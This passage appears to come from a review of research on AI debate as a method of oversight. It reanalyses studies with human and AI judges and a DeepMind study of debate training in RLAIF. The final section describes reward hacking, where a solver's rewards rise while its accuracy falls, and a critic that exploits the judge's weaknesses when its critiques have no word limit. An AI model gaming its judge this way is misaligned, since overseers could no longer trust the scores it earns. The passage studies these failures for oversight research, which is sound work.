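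The judges' general views poorly predicted whether they would get a particular claim right. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. For example, someone who trusts masks may still wrongly think that a cloth mask is as good as a surgical one.

The last two columns of the table give the share of all sessions in which the judge changed sides. Some of these figures are calculated from the accuracy and switching rates that Rahman and colleagues report.

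| Judges and procedure | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| All, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
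| All, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 19.0% | 17.6% |

Judges corrected their mistakes about as often in debates as in consultancies, but they abandoned right answers less often in debates. Judges who began with the wrong answer ended with the right one in 45% of debates and 46% of consultancies. Those who began with the right answer abandoned it in 15% of debates and 31% of consultancies. The opponent in a debate therefore seems to have helped mainly by stopping bad arguments from persuading the judge.

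Judges of consultancies mostly ended up agreeing with the consultant. They sided with 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but by the paper's own figures, judges switched sides in about 60% of those sessions. When a judge had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges gave way 61% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics.

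Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, a statistically significant difference. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. These results do not establish that debate works better for people with mainstream views, because a direct test of whether the two gaps differ gave a *p*-value of 0.13. Only about 51 people judged the 448 debates, nearly nine each on average, which makes the evidence weaker than if each debate had had a different judge.

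Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change in the version of the study they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They reported that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The lead was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was apparently only about 4 for climate change.

### Sure and wrong

Judges were overconfident after both procedures, with Brier scores of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

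These scores are easier to picture as the work of a judge who always states the same confidence. If *a* is the share of answers that are right and *c* is the stated confidence, then

$$\text{Brier score} = a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2$$

After a debate, judges got 70.1% of answers right and scored 0.231, about what they would have scored by always claiming to be 85% sure. After a consultancy, they got 60.0% right and scored 0.335, which corresponds to always claiming 91%. Real judges vary their confidence, so these equivalents are rough, but they suggest that the typical judge was still about 15 points too confident after a debate and 31 points too confident after a consultancy.

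The better score after debate doesn't prove that those judges were better at recognizing when they might be wrong. By the same formula, a judge who always claimed to be 85% confident but was right only 60.0% of the time would score about 0.30. About two thirds of the gap between 0.335 and 0.231 could therefore come from the extra right answers alone.

Consultancy had a more worrying effect on mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer. Their confidence in that answer rose about twice as much after several minutes of questioning an AI system in a consultancy as after a debate.

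### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects on which people were likely to have only a vague opinion, including mirror-image molecules, planets around other stars and supersonic aircraft. Each person first picked one of two general statements, for example that aircraft can fly faster than sound or that nobody has built one that does so reliably. The next, more specific question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so restricted an existing market, or had paid for exploratory research and then given up.

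People rated their confidence, read a debate of about 600 words, and answered the specific question again. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing they learned from an earlier one could affect the result.

In the supersonic debate, one side explained that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the American ban, prompted by worries about sonic booms, kept it off profitable routes. The other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The researchers had told one debater to stay consistent with the true general statement and the other with the false one, so the dishonest debater had to deny that practical supersonic airliners had ever flown. A debater free to choose might have told a smaller lie. But the readers had no documents to check, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

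The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, partly by discarding some responses at random. They report 507 participants, but the groups in their results add up to 493. The table shows how often each group was right.

| What people did | People | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
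| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then talked with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

### A group that started below chance

The main result is that the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Of these, 19 replaced a wrong answer with the right one and 4 did the reverse. The change was significant (*p* = 0.028) after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

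It is less clear that these people ended up better than guessers. After the debate, 53 of the 92 were right, when guessing would produce 46 on average. The probability that 92 coin tosses would land at least that far from half, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=53}^{92}\binom{92}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{92} \approx 0.175$$

A group that was only guessing would score at least this far from chance, in either direction, in about one in six experiments. Debate significantly improved the group's answers, but the group had started so low that its improved answers still did not differ significantly from chance.

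This group probably started low for two reasons. The researchers wrote wrong answers that would sound right to anyone with the false general belief, and only 9 of the 45 people who held it chose correctly before the debate. But the other four groups answered the same kind of question and started at 50% to 52%, so this group was probably also unlucky. Bad luck at the start makes a gain look larger. A group with more wrong answers also has more to correct and fewer right answers to lose.

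The size of this effect can be estimated. The debate corrected 19 of the group's 54 wrong answers and spoiled 4 of its 38 right ones. In a group that started out half right, the same rates would give

$$50\% + 50\%\times\frac{19}{54} - 50\%\times\frac{4}{38} \approx 62\%$$

That is a gain of about 12 points instead of 16, though with a higher final score.

Two other groups provide a check on this estimate, because their members also read a debate and answered alone before they talked to anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group, close to the estimate, but only from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Guessing would rarely produce the final figure (*p* ≈ 0.002), although this calculation treats the readers as independent and many had read about the same subjects. The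 combined result is still better evidence than the headline result that a short debate helps, and it puts the benefit at about ten percentage points.

Carro and colleagues also conclude that debate improves accuracy whereas consultancy does not. People were right 57.6% of the time after a debate and 48.8% after a consultancy. With 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, a gap of nine points could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.25). The changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, but ten of those points come from the debate group's lower starting accuracy. With all 324 readers included, the *p*-value for the final scores falls to about 0.11. The result is in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues', but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

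### A question the debate did not answer

The closest thing to a transfer test was asking 89 people about a related subtopic, such as the Concorde crash in 2000. They answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

The 50.6% beside this figure in the table is the group's score on the debated subtopic before they read anything. The two scores are for different questions. Because the researchers chose subtopics at random, both sets of questions should be about equally hard on average, but with a group of 89, one set could well have been a few points easier.

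Carro and colleagues found that people who answered the debated question were right 57.6% of the time, and people who answered a different question were right 58.4% of the time. The difference was not significant, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related subtopics.

But the difference may not be significant simply because the groups are small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13.3 points in favour of the debated question to 15.0 points in favour of the new one. If the benefit of a debate is about ten points, the data are compatible with all of it carrying over to new questions and also with none of it, since a 13-point disadvantage on new questions would exceed the whole benefit.

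To show that two groups benefit equally, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference they would count as none. If they chose five points, the whole confidence interval would have to fit between −5 and +5. Even if the two groups scored exactly the same, with about 58% right in each, this would take

$$n \approx 2\times 0.58\times 0.42\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 750$$

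people per group. Doing as well as the group that answered the debated question would also prove little here, since that group's own score was compatible with guessing.

The results differed by people's initial beliefs. Among the 41 who held the true general belief, accuracy was 73.2% on the debated subtopic before the debate and 70.7% on the new subtopic afterwards. Among the 48 who held the false belief, the figures were 31.3% and 47.9%. So if anything carried over to the new subtopic, it was among those who started with the false belief.

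They may have learned the truth about the general subject and applied it to the new question. But people would also score about 47.9% if the debate had made them doubt their false belief without teaching them what was true. Suppose Paul had always believed that enough salt melts any ice. Before the debate about road salt, he would have wrongly said that a barrel of strong brine can't freeze at −30 °C. Afterwards he is unsure and guesses, so people like him are now right half the time. Their score has risen, although they still can't explain anything about brine. Similarly, some mock jurors who heard opposing experts trusted neither.

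These explanations would be simple to separate. Researchers could repeat the general question at the end to see whether people had adopted the true belief or had merely become unsure of the false one. They could put the new question to people who had read a debate about something else, to see how hard that question is. They could also ask a more demanding question, such as why Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed after the American ban. People could work this out if they had understood the point about sonic booms, because there is nobody to disturb over the ocean, but not if they had learned only that Concorde existed.

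### Judges who ask and judges who read

Judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment could question the debaters, while judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment only read a transcript. The table compares the two experiments, using data from all 324 people who read a debate and then answered the question debated.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's part | Asked questions | Read only |
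| Debates per judge | About nine | One |
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with source documents | Claude Opus 4.5, without |
| Accuracy before and after | 63.2% to 70.1% | 48.5% to 58.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 45% | 35% |
| Right answers lost | 15% | 16% |

Judges who could ask questions corrected more of their mistakes than judges who could not, and gave up about as many right answers. The questions may have helped by letting judges raise whatever was keeping them from the right answer, but these judges also heard evidence from documents, spent longer on each claim and had passed through a long selection process. Khan and colleagues found no difference in accuracy when they varied only whether judges could ask questions. Without a similar experiment on people with existing opinions, nobody can say how much the questions contributed here.

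In Carro and colleagues' study, the debate group read a finished transcript, whereas the consultancy group talked with the consultant. The groups therefore differed in whether they took part, as well as in whether they saw a debate. If asking questions helps people, this difference would have favoured consultancy, so it can't explain why the debate group gained more. It could help explain why the consultancy group became so confident, since people may trust an answer more after asking about it themselves.

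Rahman and colleagues' debates gave judges more to learn from. Two AI models classified the persuasion methods in the transcripts and agreed that the debaters had presented conflicting evidence for about two thirds of the claims. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare. A judge who has weighed evidence about masks may remember some of it when judging another claim about them.

The experiment could show whether judges were learning about COVID-19 in general. Each judge gave an answer before every debate, and the average judge went through nearly nine debates about the disease. If they were learning about it in general, these initial answers should have improved in later sessions. The judges' written reasons could provide more evidence if somebody marked whether they explained the claim or only reported which side had seemed more convincing.

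### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. To test voting, they grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, without bringing them together, and counted each panel's majority answer. Before the debate, 43.1% of the panels had a majority for the right answer, and afterwards 62.5% did. When the researchers gave more weight to the votes of confident people, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

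The members of these panels learned nothing from one another. If each member is right 58.6% of the time, as the 324 readers were on average, the jury theorem predicts that an independent panel of three will be right 62.8% of the time, and the panels' actual accuracy was almost exactly that. Weighting votes by confidence got only two more of the 72 panels right than a simple majority did, so its advantage is far from certain.

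Voting also did little to help panels with the wrong starting beliefs. When at least two of the three members held the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% when at least two held the true one. An organisation overseeing an AI system on a question whose answer nobody can check would not know which kind of panel it had.

In the discussion groups, people read a debate, gave their own answer, and then joined a chat room with others. A researcher ran the chat, encouraged everyone to contribute, and ended it after three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed after the discussion. Of the 127 participants, 6 switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 7 switched from right to wrong. Participants' confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

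Other people talked with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, without being told what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant increase, and their confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1.

Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains, but the voting panels also started almost nine points lower than the people who later held discussions. The final scores are much closer, at 62.5% for majority voting and 62.2% for individuals after a discussion. The better argument for voting is that it requires nothing extra, because nobody has to meet.

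Discussion did little for the judges, although students gained a lot from watching a tutorial in pairs. The students had problems to work through and a tutor on the screen who knew the answers, while the judges had only a transcript in which two AI systems contradicted each other, and probably no one in the group knew more about mirror-image molecules than the rest. Some judges may also have come to understand the arguments better without changing their verdict, but the experiment could not have detected this without asking further questions.

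### When a judge is confident

An overseer might be able to accept verdicts from confident judges and send the rest for further checking. Carro and colleagues tested this idea on people who had read a debate. Overall, 61.3% of their answers were right. Accuracy was 74.0% for answers given with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those at 85 or above. Only 27.6% of answers were that confident.

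Confidence was therefore some indication of accuracy, although the last figure comes from only about 60 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. The confident judges were also overconfident. If 0 on this scale means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, a rating of 85 corresponds to a probability of 92.5%, but these people were right only three times out of four. Some of them may have been confident because they already knew the subject, in which case their rating is weak evidence of how well they had followed the debate.

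Judges' confidence can identify good verdicts only if the things that make judges feel sure also tend to make them right. Liu and colleagues found that the way debaters presented their arguments could by itself change verdicts, regardless of which side was right. A judge who remembers a fact about Concorde may be both sure and right, but a well-presented speech for the wrong side may make a judge sure of the wrong answer.

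In Carro and colleagues' consultancy group, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4, more than in the groups that read a debate and answered alone, while accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. If asked, these people would probably have said they had gained from the conversation. The people who read a debate and answered about it ended up less confident, at 67.9, and were right more often. Confidence also rose during the discussions, which did not improve accuracy, so a rise in confidence is poor evidence that somebody has learned something.

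People who answered on a related subtopic ended at 57.1, barely higher than they started. This may be one of the study's more reassuring results, because reading about one aspect of a subject did not convince people that they had mastered another.

Debate may also help judges less when they are confident beforehand. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates if they were unsure, but in only 33.3% if they were very sure. Carro and colleagues likewise found that people with less initial confidence gained about four points more, though this difference was not significant. Consultancy did no worse than debate at correcting confident mistakes, fixing 41.9% of them, but it led confident judges to give up a right answer twice as often.

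### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI models, which made more than 75,000 decisions. Unlike the human judges, these models already knew most of the answers, which created a problem. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before reading anything and 79.0% after a debate, a drop just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, three other commercial models hardly changed, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

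The researchers instructed the models acting as judges to hold either the true or the false general belief, so that some would begin with a mistaken view. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, although neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if they met good enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may therefore be following the first instruction, which makes it a doubtful stand-in for a person who is really mistaken.

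When AI judges discussed their answers, they mostly conformed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, and 54% of the time when the panel had to agree. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

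In panels of seven that combined different models with different invented personalities, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. The researchers changed the models and the personalities together, so they can't say which mattered.

Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about assigned identities. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and let the debaters see this description. These imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated and 69.8% for GPT-4o without an identity. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly an assigned belief overrides the model's prior knowledge. If so, an AI judge may improve after a debate partly by returning to the answer it would have given without the assigned belief, which is not possible for a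 person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules.

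## AI models in the judge's place

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a weaker AI model judge stronger ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did this to save money and test ideas faster, in experiments that took about five million calls to AI models. Training debaters to win also takes far more verdicts than people could give. A weaker model may one day be the real judge, if companies use each generation of models to supervise the next.

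AI judges do not reliably predict what a person would decide. People were more accurate than AI judges under every procedure that Khan and colleagues tested. Carro and colleagues found that debates helped people but mostly did not help AI judges, although Rahman and colleagues' AI judges did better than the people they imitated. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) warns that an AI judge may be a poor substitute for a person on subjective questions, where prior beliefs matter. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models rating debate speeches agreed with human raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another, but that strong models tended to give lower scores.

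These experiments also can't show what a person would remember. The judge model doesn't change as it reads, so a later test without the transcript would have nothing to measure. But researchers can read the judge's written reasoning to see whether it worked anything out, which they can't do with a person who reads in silence.

### Judges that can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used nine sets of questions. In three of them, only the debaters could see a relevant text. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

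Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but when the judge could see the whole problem, debate was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain wasn't significant. The weakest judge did better without a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

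Kenton and colleagues suspected that training was part of the problem, since developers mostly train models to answer questions and seldom train them to judge debates. They also said a key uncertainty was whether people could follow a superhuman AI's arguments and judge them accurately.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 paper by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, studies when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and assesses whether it is correct. Each argues for its own assessment over two rounds, and a weaker model then labels the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution alone. Neither version forces a model to defend an answer it has judged to be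 false, so this consultancy is a fairer comparison with debate than the usual kind.

The researchers used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to show whether a program worked, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The solver of each puzzle must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and then produce a new grid exactly.

Most of the solutions were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have looked fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. For wrong solutions, the score is

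$$F_1=\frac{2c}{2c+m+f}$$

where *c* is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejected, *m* is the number of wrong solutions it accepted, and *f* is the number of right solutions it rejected. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but it scores 0 on the wrong solutions and 0.82 on the right ones, for an average of only 0.41.

The table shows how many points debate added to this average compared with consultancy, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

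| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

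Debate clearly helped the judges in the top three rows. In the other two, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points, but probably not a larger one.

In the successful pairs, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted a solution in 18.3% of its verdicts after consultancy and 8.3% after debate, and it rarely rejected a right solution after either. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important mistake to prevent in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of these puzzles alone, yet about 92% of its verdicts after debate were right, which suggests that a judge can check work it couldn't have produced.

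### Checking and summarising

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was at best slightly better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's claims.

One programming problem about trees shows what checking involves. A tree is a branching diagram in which every point except the top one hangs from another. Each point's count is the number of points below it plus one for itself, and the tree's total is the sum of these counts. The program has to determine whether a tree with a given number of points and a given total exists. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point counts 3 and the two points hanging from it count 1 each. The proposer's program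 rejected totals below 3 but wrongly accepted 3.

When the judge saw only the solution, it tested the program on the problem's examples and one trivial case, and accepted it. In the debate, the critic explained what the smallest possible total was. The judge recalculated that total, added up the counts for three points, and rejected the program.

In another debate, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of checks that wrongly said the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

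When the researchers added a critic, gpt-oss-20B's score hardly changed, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with real checking fell from 82% to 31%. Counting correct verdicts alone would not reveal this drop. With the critic, the model reached most of its correct verdicts without real checking, much like Paul in the road-salt debate.

Checking may not have made the difference. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one mattered, and a judge has little to gain from checking a critic that is no better than itself. In the successful pairs, judges that saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic, as they would have if they had copied it. The evidence that they did more than copy comes from their written reasoning, which a version of Claude Opus classified. No person had tested how reliable its labels were.

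The gain from debate also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to test the program independently. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing faults in correct programs. When the researchers removed these warnings, its consultancy score rose by about eight points while its debate score hardly changed, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Like the New Jersey instructions to jurors, the warnings seem to have increased scepticism rather than sensitivity. But gpt-oss-20B did worse without them.

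Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank further, to 3.3 points, when Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen model as judge under the original instructions. The larger model scored about as well after debates as the smaller one had, but it scored higher after consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and they call their explanation a hypothesis. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, so general ability could explain much of the pattern. In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of capability. Irving and Askell had suspected the same of human judges.

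### A comparison with people who watch

An AI judge that checks the critic's claim, rather than summarising it, resembles the active observers of a tutorial, who learned more than passive ones. A judge that makes up a new case to test the claim is doing what Chi's ICAP framework calls constructive learning, because it adds something of its own instead of repeating the claim.

This is only an analogy, and nobody has tested it on people judging debates. It also doesn't fit all the evidence, because pairs of students made more comments of their own when watching a tutorial than when watching a lecture, while the two weakest AI judges did less of their own work once a critic joined in. People judging debates might also do less, since it is tempting to leave the checking to someone who seems to have done it already.

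An experiment could ask some people to summarise both sides of a debate and others to test the main objection on an example of their own. For the road-salt debate, the second group might work out what happens at −30 °C as the council spreads more and more salt. Everyone would then answer the question about the barrel of brine. If checking matters for people too, the second group should do better on this question, even if both groups give equally good verdicts.

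### Whether rebuttals help

Elasky and colleagues also showed judges a shorter debate with only the solution and the critic's opening view. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems, and the scores did not differ measurably. The shorter version was also cheaper, costing about $0.13 per puzzle with the Gemini models, compared with $0.49 for a full debate.

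Rebuttals led Qwen3-4B to accept 104 solutions it had rejected and to reject 28 it had accepted, but its score didn't improve.

Extra rounds also didn't help the AI judges in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment or in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study. This experiment's results may be weak evidence about the much longer debates that Irving and colleagues had in mind, because a single objection here could already point to something small enough to check. For a million-line program, the critic's first objection might itself need a long argument.

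A rebuttal should matter most when the critic is wrong. Critics objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of the programming debates. In one of these, the critic left out a line when tracing the program. The proposer pointed this out, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge who had read only the opening would have had to find the missing line alone.

A rebuttal might also clear up something a human judge found unclear in the opening. That could improve the judge's understanding without changing the verdict, and none of these experiments would have detected the improvement.

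### Training debaters with a weaker judge

The models in these experiments had not trained for debate with the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) examines the effect of such training in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that an AI model scores the answers. A common problem with this kind of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

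The researchers trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The model first acted as a solver, writing a solution, and then as a critic, writing a critique of it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it, so six acceptances gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

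Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy close to its peak. Developers without an answer key would need that stability, because they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training then.

Debate also raised the peak slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The improvement in the peak is less certain than the rest of the result because it comes from only three training runs without a critic and four with one. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge overstates their certainty.

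As training without a critic went on, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. But in the debates, it continued to go through the solution step by step. The same judge can therefore check more or less carefully depending on the arguments it reads.

These results depended on a word limit for critiques. In early trials without one, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the contest balanced and the training steady, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. A hundred words may be enough to point out a missing step but too few to teach someone why it matters. Carro and colleagues also limited their debaters to 100 words per turn, to keep human readers' attention. Nobody has tested whether people would learn more from longer critiques.

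An extra round in which the solver could reply to the critique also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. With the reply, this judge remained more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them in debates between models that had not trained together.

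Training a critic to convince the judge of the truth was harder than training it to recognize the truth. In a side experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They don't know why, but suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too unlikely to change its verdict.

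Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, so the gap between people and superhuman AI could cause different problems. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right even if the reasoning behind it was flawed, so it sometimes had to solve the problem itself after finding a mistake. A debate is not supposed to require a judge to do that. Unlike this judge, a person who read thousands of debates about mathematics would probably learn some mathematics.
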